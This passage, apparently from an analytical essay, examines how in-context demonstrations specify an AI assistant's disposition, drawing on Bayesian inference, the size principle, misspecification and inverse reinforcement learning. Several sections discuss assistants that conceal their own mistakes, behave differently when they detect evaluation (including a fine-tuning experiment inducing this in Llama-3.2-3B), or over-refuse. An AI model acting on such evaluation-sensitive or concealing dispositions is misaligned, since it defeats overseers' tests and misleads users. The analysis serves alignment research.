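Theorem 1 of Xie and colleagues requires enough evidence to rule out every wrong concept, while their Theorem 2 covers wrong concepts too similar to the right one to be ruled out. If even unlimited demonstrations cannot rule out a wrong concept, it must predict nearly the same text as the right one, so a model that follows it will make few additional errors.

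In simplified notation, the bound in the limit of unlimited demonstrations is

error ≤ lowest possible error + g⁻¹( C · γ · ε / (k − 1) )

As before, k is the length of a demonstration in tokens and ε is the most misleading evidence one join can contribute. C is a constant, and g⁻¹ converts a difference in log loss into a difference in error rate. The ways a concept can vary differ in how strongly they affect the output, and γ is the ratio of the strongest effect to the weakest.

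Xie and colleagues describe the extra error as shrinking roughly in proportion to 1/k. But under their formula for g, g(δ) is close to δ²/2 once the error is small, so the bound shrinks only in proportion to 1/√k. Demonstrations would then have to be four times as long to halve the bound. Theorem 2 also assumes that predictions change smoothly as the concept varies. A third theorem drops this assumption but averages the error over test inputs of random length.

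This reassurance applies only to requests like those in the demonstrations, because Xie and colleagues draw the test input from the same distribution as the demonstrated inputs. In the example with two hidden numbers, changing w₂ has no effect on the answer to (1,0). The weakest effect is therefore zero, which makes γ infinite and the bound useless. Two concepts that differ only in w₂ agree on every demonstration but disagree on every request of the form (0,1).

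An experiment in *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* (2025) fits this account only loosely. Models had to propose hypotheses to explain observations about categories and their members. Eight worked demonstrations with the same depth of category hierarchy as the test question helped slightly more than eight simpler ones, which brought no significant improvement. The simpler demonstrations differed in both difficulty and kind, so it is unclear which difference mattered.

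### Situations that rarely come up

A difference between dispositions can be important even if it rarely appears in ordinary requests. For example, two assistants might behave identically except when they notice an earlier mistake of their own that the user has missed, which happens in 1 conversation in 200. The candid assistant admits the mistake nine times in ten, and the evasive one does so one time in ten.

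The candid assistant is nine times as likely as the other to admit such a mistake. If the model starts with even odds, one demonstration of an admission raises them to 9 to 1 and a second raises them to 81 to 1, so two are enough to pass 20 to 1. Only one conversation in 200 provides any evidence, so an author who picks conversations at random will need about 400, on average, to include two that help.

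| Random demonstrations | Chance that none shows the situation | Chance that at least two do |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95% | 0.1% |
| 30 | 86% | 1% |
| 250 | 29% | 36% |
| 400 | 13% | 59% |
| 950 | 1% | 95% |

With 30 demonstrations, by which point the assistant curves had flattened, the model would probably have no evidence about which assistant the author wanted. Even with 250, the most Zhao and colleagues put in a prompt, the odds would usually be below 20 to 1.

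Evidence about style accumulates far faster because style appears in every reply. If each demonstration made a friendly style nine times as probable as a curt one, two demonstrations would push the odds past 20 to 1, while candor about mistakes would take 400. The model would quickly look like the intended assistant, and someone reading its replies might assume that it had learned the rest of the disposition.

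Ordinary benchmarks are unlikely to correct this impression. The situation arises in 0.5% of conversations, and the two assistants respond differently in 80% of those, or 0.4% of all conversations. A test with 80 random conversations has a 67% chance of not including the situation. Its score could stay almost flat while it was still unsettled whether the model would conceal its mistakes.

If the author's source of conversations never includes the situation, no number of demonstrations will change the prior odds between the two assistants. This can work out well if the prior already favors the desired behavior, as it seems to have done with harmlessness in Askell and colleagues' experiment.

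### When more examples count against a broad reading

Demonstrations can also move the odds in the wrong direction, rather than leave them unchanged. If a colleague lists three restaurants she likes and all of them are Thai, you might reasonably conclude that she likes Thai food in particular, because three Thai restaurants in a row would be a coincidence if she liked all kinds equally. But the list is also consistent with her liking every kind of restaurant.

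When a learner infers a set from examples, each new example favors smaller sets that contain all the examples over larger ones. Cognitive scientists call this the size principle. Peterson and Griffiths (2017), in *Evidence for the size principle in semantic and perceptual domains*, explain it with a learner who assumes that the examples are random draws from some set. If the set has |h| members, each has a probability of 1/|h| of being drawn, so n independent examples have a probability of 1/|h|ⁿ. This probability falls more slowly for smaller sets, so their advantage grows with every example.

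Suppose an author wants a disposition to apply in 100 kinds of situation but takes every demonstration from the same 10. Each demonstration is ten times as probable if the disposition applies only in those 10 than if it applies in all 100. After three demonstrations, the evidence favors the narrow reading by 1,000 to 1. Even if the model's prior odds were 100 to 1 for the broad reading, the odds would now be 10 to 1 for the narrow one, and a fourth demonstration would raise them to 100 to 1.

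Human similarity judgments approximately follow the principle. Peterson and Griffiths tested it with ratings of how similar pairs of things are and lists of their features, such as "has wings". The principle predicts that features shared by fewer things contribute more to similarity, with a correlation of −1 between the logarithm of a feature's weight and the logarithm of the number of things that have it. The average correlation was −0.43 across 15 categories, −0.63 across 17 other datasets and about −0.42 across five sets of photographs. The correlations were almost always negative, as predicted, but other factors clearly affected the ratings too.

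The factor of ten per demonstration depends on how the learner thinks the author chose the situations. If the author picked 10 convenient kinds of situation without regard to where the disposition applies, the choice is equally probable under both readings, so it doesn't favor the narrow one. Peterson and Griffiths also describe a derivation by Navarro and Perfors that doesn't need random sampling. It assumes that learners prefer features shared by things that resemble one another. This explains why smaller sets get more weight, but not why the odds would multiply with each further example.

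The principle may apply to base models, since they predict the requests in a document as well as the replies. In Xie and colleagues' theory, the input tokens are also evidence about the source. But a base model can explain a narrow set of requests without assuming a narrow disposition. A document with 50 questions about geography might be a geography quiz, answered by someone who would be equally helpful about cooking. If the model allows for that possibility, the repeated topic is evidence about the document but very little evidence about the character.

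The decline on follow-up questions in Zhao and colleagues' experiments may be an example, since their demonstrations all ended after one reply. Suppose that half of a general assistant's conversations continue past the first reply. A conversation that stops there is then twice as probable from a source that always gives exactly one reply, and ten such conversations favor that source by about 1,000 to 1. The size principle therefore predicts a decline. It also predicts that two-turn demonstrations should help, as they did.

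Other details fit the principle less well. With a factor of two per demonstration, most of the drop in scores should occur within the first 10 or 20 demonstrations, but the scores seem to have fallen more gradually. The principle also doesn't explain why six two-turn demonstrations produced lower scores than three. A simpler explanation is that each new request in the prompt was unrelated to the previous one, so the model learned to treat the user's follow-up as an unrelated question. That would mean the model copied a pattern in the prompt without inferring anything about the range of a disposition.

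### When no available character fits

Even perfect coverage may not be enough if the model has no concept that matches the demonstrations, a problem called misspecification. Bayes' rule still moves the weight toward whichever concept fits best. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006) show in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* that the posterior gathers around the possibilities with the smallest KL divergence from the true source. Their result covers models with infinitely many parameters, so making a model very flexible doesn't by itself remove the problem.

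For example, suppose an author wants an assistant that declines 30% of borderline requests, and writes a prompt in which exactly 30% of the demonstrations are refusals. The model assigns equal prior probability to only two characters, a lenient one that declines 10% and a strict one that declines 60%. The target's divergence is 0.154 nats from the lenient character and 0.184 from the strict one, so each demonstration raises the log odds of the lenient character by 0.03 nats on average.

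| Demonstrations | Of which refusals | Odds for the lenient character | Predicted refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 35% |
| 10 | 3 | 1.4 to 1 | 31% |
| 50 | 15 | 4.5 to 1 | 19% |
| 100 | 30 | 20 to 1 | 12% |
| 200 | 60 | 414 to 1 | 10% |

The model comes closest to the desired behavior while it is still uncertain between the two characters, because a mixture of them happens to refuse at about the right rate. With more demonstrations, the model becomes certain of a character that refuses a third as often as the author wanted. Performance would improve slightly, then get worse, then level off, even though every demonstration was accurate and the model followed Bayes' rule.

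A real model probably has characters between these two and may be able to combine parts of several. If so, the gap may be small for something as simple as a refusal rate. It could be larger for an unusual combination of traits, because the character closest in KL divergence may not be the closest in values.

KL divergence measures differences in wording and differences in honesty on the same scale. Suppose no available character combines the intended style with candor about mistakes. One character has the right style but conceals its mistakes. This lowers its fit by about 2.2 nats in 1 demonstration in 200, or 0.011 nats per demonstration on average. Another is candid, but its slightly different style lowers its fit by 0.1 nats in every demonstration. After 100 random demonstrations, the average evidence favors the evasive character by more than 7,000 to 1, although most people would prefer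 the candid one.

Misspecification can also make a learner's confidence misleading. In *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012) consider a learner that estimates an average but assumes the wrong standard deviation for the data. If the true standard deviation is ten times the assumed one, the learner's 95% intervals will contain the correct average only about 16% of the time. More data narrows the intervals but does not raise that rate.

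The posterior may never converge. *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (Berk, 1966) gives an example of this, which can't happen under the usual conditions when the model is correct. For example, if two characters fit the demonstrations equally badly, chance variation in the next few demonstrations can keep shifting the weight between them. The behavior a prompt produces could then depend on which examples it happened to include, even if it included hundreds.

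### Dispositions that agree on every example

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, considers the reverse problem, in which an evaluator tries to infer a model's disposition from its behavior. The same logic applies when a model has to infer from demonstrations the disposition their author intended. Santos-Grueiro uses "normative indistinguishability" for distinct dispositions that produce identical observations, and calls a disposition verifiable under a test if no other disposition would produce the same distribution of results.

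The main theorem makes three assumptions:

- The evaluator observes behavior in only a finite set of situations.
- Some possible dispositions respond to signs that a test is under way.
- At least two dispositions behave identically in the observed situations and differently elsewhere.

When two dispositions produce identical behavior in a set of situations, no test restricted to those situations can identify which one is present. Every possible test result has the same probability under both dispositions, so no rule for interpreting the results can tell them apart better than chance.

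The theorem is correct, but its third assumption, that there are two dispositions the test can't distinguish, already contains most of the conclusion. The proof doesn't need the assumption about signs of a test. For example, a test about cooking can't distinguish two dispositions that differ only on questions about tax law, whether or not the model can recognize a test. Santos-Grueiro presents the result as conditional, not as a universal impossibility. The theorem doesn't address the practical question of how likely such pairs are.

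In a toy simulation, two agents with nearly identical test results behaved very differently when conditions changed. The agents had to reach a goal without touching lava, and the test layouts always had visible guardrails. The first agent avoided the lava everywhere, while the second took a risky shortcut when there were few guardrails. Across 100,000 runs each in the test layouts, the first agent failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. When only half of the layouts had guardrails, the first failed 0.024% of the time and the second 48%.

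A language model can learn a disposition that depends on a condition, even though learners favor simple explanations and "avoids lava" is simpler than "avoids lava when there are guardrails". Santos-Grueiro needed only about 1,500 training examples to make Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct output one label when told it was being evaluated and another when told it was in ordinary use. The model did this perfectly on new requests. When Santos-Grueiro reworded these statements, however, it gave the right label only 15.9% of the time, so it had mostly learned to react to particular wording.

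This experiment shows that ordinary training can produce a conditional disposition when the examples include both behaviors. It doesn't show that a learner would acquire one from examples of only the good behavior, which are what an author writes to demonstrate a well-behaved assistant. The objection from simplicity therefore still holds in a weaker form. If two dispositions agree on every demonstration, the odds between them never change, so one that started out a thousand times less probable than the other stays that way.

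A base model's prior probably depends on more than simplicity. Its training data includes fiction and news reports about many people who behave well only while someone is watching, and a prompt full of flawless conversations might even resemble such a person's public statements. Measuring how much weight a model gives to these characters is hard, because it requires situations in which they would behave differently from people who always behave well.

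Santos-Grueiro also derives a bound on how much an agent's behavior can differ between testing and ordinary use. If the agent's observations give it I nats of information about whether it is in a test, the frequency of any action can differ between the two settings by at most √(2I). The difference is at most 20 percentage points if I is 0.02, and zero if the two settings look exactly alike. A prompt author could apply the same idea as a partial remedy by taking demonstrations from the requests that users will actually make. The model would then have no basis for treating the demonstrated cases as special, though situations that are rare among users would still be rare in the prompt.

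### Choosing examples that separate dispositions

Many of these problems come from demonstrations that are random or too similar. An author who worries that the model might conceal its mistakes can deliberately write two conversations that provide the same evidence as 400 random ones. Variety also counteracts the size principle. If a disposition might apply only in 10 kinds of situation, a single demonstration from an eleventh rules out that limit, no matter how many earlier demonstrations supported it.

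Alpay and Alakkad give an exact condition for when chosen examples determine the response to a particular request. The examples are enough if, for every two remaining dispositions that would respond differently to that request, at least one example also gets different responses from them. Repeating an example that all the remaining dispositions would answer the same way adds nothing. If each example eliminated half of the remaining dispositions, 10 examples could single out one from 1,000.

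This changes how to interpret an early plateau, because ten demonstrations that each distinguish between different candidate dispositions may determine more of the target disposition than hundreds of ordinary ones. The eight-demonstration version of URIAL is a modest example, since its one extra demonstration about safety probably explains much of the rise in Llama-2-7b's safety score.

Alpay and Alakkad prove that finding the smallest sufficient set of examples is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly. But people writing examples rarely need the smallest set. They can repeatedly add whichever example distinguishes the most remaining pairs of dispositions. The resulting set is larger than the smallest one by a factor of at most about the logarithm of the number of pairs.

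Choosing demonstrations deliberately has a drawback if the model treats them as typical. A prompt made up mostly of dilemmas and dangerous requests might lead it to treat ordinary questions as dangerous and refuse too often. Including some ordinary requests should help, although this leaves less room for more informative examples.

It is harder to know which dispositions to separate. In Alpay and Alakkad's tasks, the full list of possibilities is known in advance, but nobody has such a list for the characters a base model might adopt. An author can only write examples that distinguish the intended assistant from alternatives that someone has thought of. An author who never considers that an assistant might hide its mistakes probably won't include a conversation in which the assistant admits one.

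## Causes of a plateau other than completed inference

On the Bayesian account, assistant behavior levels off after 10 to 30 demonstrations because the model has finished inferring what kind of character wrote them. The demonstrations may leave parts of that character undetermined, but more examples of the same kind won't settle them. Behavior can also level off for reasons unrelated to inference, and some experiments suggest that language models don't update their beliefs as Bayes' rule requires.

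### A consistency test for Bayesian learners

Suppose a model has seen 50 tosses of a bent coin and gives heads a 30% chance on the next one. It then makes up 25 further tosses, and someone asks it about the toss after those. If the made-up tosses contain many heads, the model should raise its estimate, and if they contain few, it should lower it. Averaged over many made-up continuations, the estimate should still be 30%, because the model has received no new information about the coin. In symbols, for any number of steps k,

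p(toss n+1 | first n tosses) = p(toss n+k | first n tosses)

This is the martingale property. *Martingale Score* (2025) states it in terms of beliefs, saying that a Bayesian's current belief should not predict the direction of the next update. The property must hold for any Bayesian learner that treats its observations as exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Coin tosses are exchangeable, and so are demonstrations drawn at random from a dataset.

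Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested six models, including Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, on coin tosses, numbers from a bell curve, and short patient records with a fever and a diagnosis. The researchers told each model the kind of data, showed it between 20 and 100 observations, and had it generate many continuations. They compared the earlier and later parts of the continuations, and checked whether the generated values were related to one another as a Bayesian's would be. A third test measured how much the continuations differed from one another, which indicates how uncertain the model is about the coin. For a Bayesian, that spread should halve when the number of observed tosses quadruples.

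With coin tosses, most models passed the first two tests when the continuation was half as long as the observed data, although GPT-4 often failed. Failures became more common when the continuation was twice as long, and when it was ten times as long, Llama-2 and Mistral drifted steadily toward one side of the coin. With a bell curve centered on −1, every model tested except GPT-3.5 clearly failed, and GPT-3.5's numbers were bunched more tightly than those of a Bayesian who knew the true spread would be. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on the patient records.

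As the number of observed tosses grew, uncertainty shrank more slowly than the Bayesian rate in Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5, while Mistral-7B and the largest GPT-3 came closer to that rate. Falck and colleagues conclude that their results falsify the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian.

That conclusion is hard to dispute for exact Bayesian inference, but drift over long continuations is weak evidence about demonstrations. A model with a 1% chance of going off track at each generated value has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 100 values. These errors build up because the model reads its own output, whereas the demonstrations in a prompt come from a person or a dataset. Also, the two instruction-tuned models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, generally did worst, and the assistant experiments used base models.

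The slow decline in uncertainty is more relevant, but it can't explain an early plateau, because a learner that gets too little from each observation should level off later than an ideal Bayesian. It is, however, consistent with the fitted personality curves, which needed a discount on later demonstrations.

Other work has found smaller violations. In *From Drift to Coherence* (2026), the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B drifted at first on common-sense questions and then settled, so the violation was largely transient. *Position* (2025) reports that in networks trained specifically to make Bayesian predictions, uncertainty shrinks slightly over the first few generated steps, though it should stay level, and then stabilizes. A small violation therefore doesn't rule out a useful approximation to Bayesian inference.

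### Bayesian on average

An exact Bayesian would make the same prediction regardless of the order of the demonstrations, but language models often don't. *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization* (Chlon, Khamis and colleagues, 2025) argues that this departure from Bayesian prediction is a matter of degree. For any reference Bayesian predictor, a model's total excess log loss equals the KL divergence of its predictions from the reference's, summed over the sequence. If the divergence averaged 0.01 nats per demonstration, the total excess loss over 30 demonstrations would be only 0.3 nats.

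They also compared the models with a simpler learner that predicts only from observed frequencies, so after three heads in a row it would give tails a probability of zero. The models' predictions were closer to the Bayesian ones, especially when there was little data. Chlon and colleagues traced the dependence on order to the positional encoding, the part of the network that represents each token's position.

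The fitted learning curves average over many selections of demonstrations, so a model can follow a Bayesian curve on average while departing from it on individual prompts. A good fit to the average doesn't establish that inference caused the plateau, since a different process could produce the same average.

### Weak use of long prompts

A plateau can occur because the model fails to use the later demonstrations, or stops using the earlier ones as the prompt grows. Training a model to accept long prompts doesn't guarantee that it will use them well, and the training may have drawbacks.

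In *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch*, Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) trained models with 20 million to 750 million parameters on 10 billion tokens from long books. They varied only the context window, from 512 to 32,768 tokens. Scores on language-understanding and knowledge questions peaked at a window of about 2,048 tokens and then declined. Prediction of ordinary text was best at about 8,192 tokens. Among released models, the long-context versions of Phi-3 and OLMo 3 did worse than the short-context versions, with and without demonstrations.

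One possible explanation is that training stores less information in a model's weights when the surrounding text already supplies it. An experiment tested this by fine-tuning Qwen3 models on questions accompanied by eight documents, varying how many were relevant. Models trained with more relevant documents later did better when given helpful documents, but worse when given misleading ones or none.

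A few demonstrations can't contain everything a good assistant knows, so a model given an assistant prompt has to rely heavily on what is in its weights. If long-context training makes the model rely more on the prompt and less on its weights, it might lower the level at which assistant behavior plateaus. But it doesn't explain why a single model's curve flattens as demonstrations are added, and greater reliance on the prompt ought to make long lists of demonstrations more useful.

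A model may also encode information from its prompt without being able to use it. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) arranged unrelated words on a hidden grid and gave models long sequences in which each word was a grid neighbor of the one before. In open models with 4 to 27 billion parameters, the internal states came to reflect the grid. The models could continue the sequence directly, but they did much worse when the sequence was in a user's message and a few formatting tokens came before the answer.

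The researchers then added examples of a rule, such as "two steps down", and asked the models to apply it to a new word. On a four-by-four grid, accuracy was about 40%. When the prompt listed every word's coordinates instead, some models scored above 75%, so the rule wasn't the main difficulty. Longer sequences didn't help. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had some success when the words lay along a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. Today's leading models are much stronger and may do better.

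If demonstrations work the same way, a fortieth example could change a model's internal state without changing its replies. This seems more likely for unfamiliar details, such as a company's unusual refusal policy, than for a friendly and helpful manner that appears often in pretraining data.

More processing can sometimes recover the unused information. In *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep*, Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to 1.2 billion parameters to make extra passes over each completed stretch of 256 tokens. On tasks such as reversing words and removing symbols, the ordinary model often plateaued as demonstrations accumulated, while the models with extra passes kept improving. The examples evidently still contained useful information when the ordinary model stopped benefiting. The comparison isn't entirely even, because two or four passes also took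 roughly two or four times as much training computation.

Extra processing can't supply information that the examples lack. *An Asymptotic Theory of Chain-of-Thought in In-Context Learning* (Takanami and Pehlevan, 2026) shows this in a simplified model that estimates a list of hidden numbers from examples and refines its estimate step by step. If there are fewer examples than hidden numbers, the error can't fall to zero, however many steps the model takes. With half as many examples as numbers, and ten noise-free pretraining tasks per number, the paper's formula predicts that the error levels off at 56% of its starting value. With fewer than six pretraining tasks per number, additional steps eventually increase the error. A plateau that persists despite extra processing could therefore reflect either uninformative examples or inadequate pretraining.

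### Copied formats and the order of examples

Demonstrations share a layout as well as a disposition. The first few examples are enough to show a warm opening, numbered points and a closing summary, so a model that copied only the layout would stop improving early. That model would also be inferring something from the examples, but something much narrower than honesty or helpfulness.

Some of the assistant results look like copying. Zhao and colleagues found that the URIAL prompt mainly affected the first few tokens of a reply, and that scores on follow-up questions fell when every demonstration ended after one reply. But copying can't explain why Askell and colleagues' models became more harmless when given 14 conversations that contained no refusals. An experimenter could distinguish copying from inference by demonstrating the same behavior in letters, chat messages and plain paragraphs.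 If the early improvement depends on a shared layout, mixing layouts should reduce it.

Falck and colleagues cite earlier work in which changing only the order of demonstrations moved a model's accuracy on text classification from among the best results available to random guessing. Order effects could produce a plateau if recent demonstrations reduce the influence of older ones. For example, suppose each new demonstration reduces the influence of all the earlier ones by 10%. The combined influence of all the demonstrations could never exceed that of ten demonstrations at full strength, and a prompt with 30 would have 96% of that maximum. The curve would flatten in the same range as the curve for assistant behavior, even if every demonstration contained something new.

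Averaging a model's predictions over several orders of the same demonstrations can test whether order contributes to the plateau. The log loss of the averaged prediction can't be higher than the average log loss of the separate orders, and the difference is the average extra loss from using a single arbitrary order. If averaging substantially improved performance at the plateau, order would be part of the cause.

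Mistral-7B-v0.2 sorted messages into categories best with its longest prompt, so neither fading influence nor weak use of long prompts can be a general problem for it. It could still have trouble combining many examples into a general pattern, since sorting a message may only require finding a similar example.

### Scores that miss improvement

Sometimes the model improves but the test doesn't detect it. With AlpacaEval's 805 comparisons, a win rate of 15% has a sampling error of roughly 1.3 percentage points, so a single run could easily miss a real improvement of one point. Using the same questions each time and averaging several runs reduces the noise, but neither helps if the judge overlooks the quality that improved. A judge that favors confident, well-organized answers might not raise an assistant's score when it becomes more candid about its mistakes.

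Lee and colleagues relied mainly on log loss while developing their method, partly because benchmark scores can depend on minor details of formatting and scoring. Loss also changes smoothly, so it can reveal progress that a pass-or-fail test would miss. But when *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* tested models on invented formal languages, loss fell on both grammatical strings and strings with small grammatical errors as examples accumulated. The falling loss therefore didn't show that the models could tell the two apart.

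The researchers therefore also measured how reliably a model gave grammatical strings a higher probability than strings with one error. A similar test for an assistant could compare the probabilities of an honest reply and a nearly identical one that hides a mistake. This test would measure a specific part of the disposition without relying on a judge's overall impression.

An insensitive benchmark can't fully explain the assistant plateau, because the same judge gave clearly higher scores to the official fine-tuned models. Still, the judge's scores could reflect a fine-tuned model's better mathematics but not what a prompted model learned about when to refuse from a hundred more demonstrations.

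### When new examples are as predictable as old ones

The formal-language study compares a model's loss on strings already in the prompt with its loss on new ones, which helps locate the limit of what the model can learn from a prompt. The model can copy a string it has already seen, so its loss on those strings is a practical floor for its loss on new ones, and the gap between the two is the room left for improvement.

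The gap closed in most of the 18 models. For Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, it closed within 1,536 examples, which take up about 77,000 of the 128,000 tokens in their context windows. The Llama-2 models filled their windows at roughly 80 examples, before the gap closed.

A closed gap marks the limit of a model's in-context learning, which may be well short of what could be learned from the examples. With up to 32 examples in its prompt, Llama-3.1-8B scored below 0.6 at telling grammatical strings from those with one error, where guessing would score 0.5. After fine-tuning on about 512 strings, every model scored above 0.99. The gap can also close because the model gets worse at using the strings in its prompt.

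### What fine-tuning on the same examples shows

If training on a set of examples keeps improving a model after prompting with the same examples has stopped helping, the examples still held usable information. Completed inference therefore can't fully explain the plateau.

The formal languages allow a fairly clean comparison, because fine-tuning and prompting used the same strings and the researchers compared the best result from each. Fine-tuning did better in most models, and its lead grew with the number of examples. In Mistral-7B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-2-7B, prompting came close. Fine-tuning could go through the strings up to 50 times, whereas repeating them in the prompt made the results worse. Fine-tuning's lead disappeared when the researchers tested the models on languages with altered rules, so what it had learned was specific to the original language. A disposition has to carry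 over to new situations, so this kind of advantage might not help much in teaching one.

The argument is weaker for assistant behavior, and the two models that Zhao and colleagues studied behaved differently. On Mistral, fine-tuning outperformed prompting only when it used more examples than would fit in the prompt, so there is no prompted score with the same number of examples for comparison. The additional examples held useful information, but a longer prompt might have conveyed it too.

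On Llama, fine-tuning needed thousands of examples to match the best prompts. Its improvement up to that point could mean only that fine-tuning learns more slowly from small sets, so it isn't evidence that prompting left anything in the examples unused. The best evidence for that comes from follow-up questions, where single-turn examples improved both models' answers when used for fine-tuning but worsened them when used in prompts.

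Llama-3.1-8B was among the worst models at learning a formal language from its prompt, yet demonstrations turned it into a reasonable assistant faster than fine-tuning did. This may be because the assistant prompt mostly selects a character the model can already produce, rather than teaching it a new pattern. However, two tasks and one model are weak evidence for this explanation.

Part of the Bayesian account could still be correct even if fine-tuning clearly outperformed prompting. A model can infer with certainty that it should act as the assistant and still play the part imperfectly, and fine-tuning can improve its performance by changing the weights. Such gains would show that prompting had left information unused, but not that the model's inference about which character to adopt was incomplete. Completed inference therefore better explains how early the curve flattens than the level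 it reaches.

### Telling the causes apart

Changing one feature of an experiment at a time would help separate these explanations. For example, an experimenter could vary prompt length without changing the number of examples by putting neutral filler text between them. Several causes may operate at once, so the table lists the results to expect if each were the main cause.

| Main cause | More varied examples | Longer prompt, same examples | A different score | Training instead of prompting |
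|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed inference | Little change in general manner | Little change | General manner stays flat on any score | Same character, better performance |
| Weak use of long prompts | Little gain once the prompt is long | Performance falls | Most scores stay flat or fall | Gains continue |
| Copied format | Mixing formats reduces the early gain | Little change | Scores that ignore format improve less | Model may copy the format too |
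| Sensitivity to order | Later examples have the most effect | Little change if the order is the same | Scores for separate orders vary widely | Gains continue if training reshuffles the examples |
| Insensitive test or judge | No visible change | No visible change | A harder or finer test shows gains | Also looks flat on the original test |

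## What examples alone can specify about values

A model might respond exactly as the person who wrote its demonstrations would in every kind of situation they cover, yet have learned the wrong motive for those responses. A writer who always mentions a drug's side effects may care about honesty, about health or about avoiding lawsuits, and these motives lead to different responses in situations the demonstrations don't cover. Since the 1960s, engineers and economists have studied how much behavior reveals about motives, and several of their results are exact.

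### Many values behind one behavior

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of working out what an agent wants from what it does. The agent's actions move it between situations. Its policy is the rule that picks an action in each situation, and its reward function scores how good each situation is. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out which reward functions make an observed policy the best available, and found that there are usually many.

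Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the condition. A policy π is optimal exactly when, for every action a,

(P_π − P_a) · (I − γP_π)⁻¹ · R ≥ 0

R is the list of rewards, and γ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less. P_π and P_a hold the probabilities of what happens next under the policy and under action a. The product of the last two factors is the total reward the agent can expect from each situation if it follows the policy. The condition means that following the policy for one step leads somewhere at least as good as taking any other action.

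A reward of zero everywhere always satisfies the condition, because it makes every policy equally good. If two reward functions satisfy it, so does any weighted average of them. Watching the same policy in the same environment for longer doesn't rule out any of these reward functions, because the observer is already assumed to know the policy perfectly.

Amin and Singh distinguish two kinds of this ambiguity. Representational unidentifiability is harmless because it covers changes that never affect behavior, such as doubling every reward or adding 5 to each. Experimental unidentifiability occurs when two reward functions lead to the same behavior in the observed environment but would lead to different behavior in another.

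Their example is an agent in a maze that always takes the shortest path to a square x and stays there. It may care only about x, or it may also like a second square, y, somewhat less and pass through it whenever that doesn't lengthen the path. Moving the walls reveals that y does attract the agent. In another layout, the agent goes to y when y is at most 4 steps away and x is at least 11. If each step of delay reduces a reward by 20%, then y must be worth at least 21% as much as x, because x is 7 steps farther away and 0.8⁷ is 0.21. No number of walks through the original maze could provide this information.

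An experimenter who can build any environment needs surprisingly few to estimate an agent's values. Amin and Singh's procedure first finds the situations the agent values most and least by having it choose between two situations at a time, with many such choices in parallel. It then offers the agent a choice between each remaining situation and a gamble that yields either the best or the worst, adjusting the odds until the agent is nearly indifferent. For 100 situations and a precision of 1%, this takes about 21 environments.

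Amin and Singh also simulated a more limited experimenter, who could only move walls in a 10-by-10 maze. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. With a single maze, even the best method misjudged the reward of at least one square by more than 5. They found that they could identify the rewards effectively by choosing each new maze to rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible.

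Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, studied agents that choose somewhat randomly, taking better actions more often. Such behavior reveals more than always taking the best action would, because the frequencies show how strongly the agent prefers one action to another, but it still doesn't determine the rewards. With 10 situations and 4 actions in each, there are 40 unknown rewards, but the policy supplies only 30 independent numbers, since the four probabilities in each situation must add up to 1. The other 10 numbers, which correspond to how good the agent considers each situation in the long run, can take any value.

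An agent may value an action for itself or for what it leads to. An assistant that asks clarifying questions may value asking, or it may value the better answer that usually follows. Either way, it would behave the same until a user had already supplied every detail. Cao and colleagues prove that observing the same agent in sufficiently different environments, or with two different discounts on future rewards, determines its rewards up to an added constant.

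### Two orderings that part in a new conflict

The same problem arises with a few demonstrations of an assistant's values. In this example, the assistant cares about safety, honesty and pleasing the user, and always follows whichever value at stake it ranks highest. Two possible assistants both rank pleasing the user last, but rank safety and honesty in opposite orders.

| Situation | Values in conflict | Safety above honesty | Honesty above safety |
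|---|---|---|---|
| A user hopes to hear that a weak poem is good | Honesty, pleasing the user | Says it is weak | Says it is weak |
| An angry user wants a neighbor's address | Safety, pleasing the user | Declines | Declines |
| A violent man asks a hotel's assistant whether his former partner is there, and a refusal would give her away | Safety, honesty | Says she isn't | Says she is |

Three values can be ranked in six ways. The poem rules out three of them and the address rules out one more, which leaves the two in the table. A hundred more poems and addresses would not distinguish between those two rankings, but a single demonstration of the hotel case would.

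Ten values can be ranked in more than 3.6 million ways, and there are 45 possible conflicts between two values. An author who knows the intended ranking needs only nine demonstrations to specify it, one for each pair of adjacent values. But all nine are necessary, because without the conflict between the fourth and fifth values, for example, a ranking with those two swapped would still fit demonstrations of all 44 other conflicts.

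Real values are harder to specify than a fixed ranking. Most people would accept a small risk to avoid a serious lie and tell a small lie to avoid a serious risk, so an author also has to show how large a risk justifies a given lie. The maze experiment with 4 and 11 steps measures that kind of trade-off, which takes more examples to specify than a ranking does.

### When the demonstrator makes mistakes

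Everything so far assumes we know how an agent's goals produce its behavior. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) models this relationship as a function from rewards to behavior. An observer can't distinguish two reward functions that this function maps to the same behavior, so which goals the observer can tell apart depends on how we assume people pursue them.

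People pursue their goals imperfectly, and their mistakes follow patterns. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) therefore ask whether an observer can infer both a person's reward function and their planner, which can be any function that turns a reward function into a policy. They first prove that any reward function fits any behavior, given a suitable planner. One such planner ignores the reward function and always produces the observed behavior.

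The usual answer to a result like this is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and they describe three explanations that fit any behavior at all:

- The person wants nothing and behaves this way regardless.
- The person wants to do exactly what they did at each moment, and chooses accordingly.
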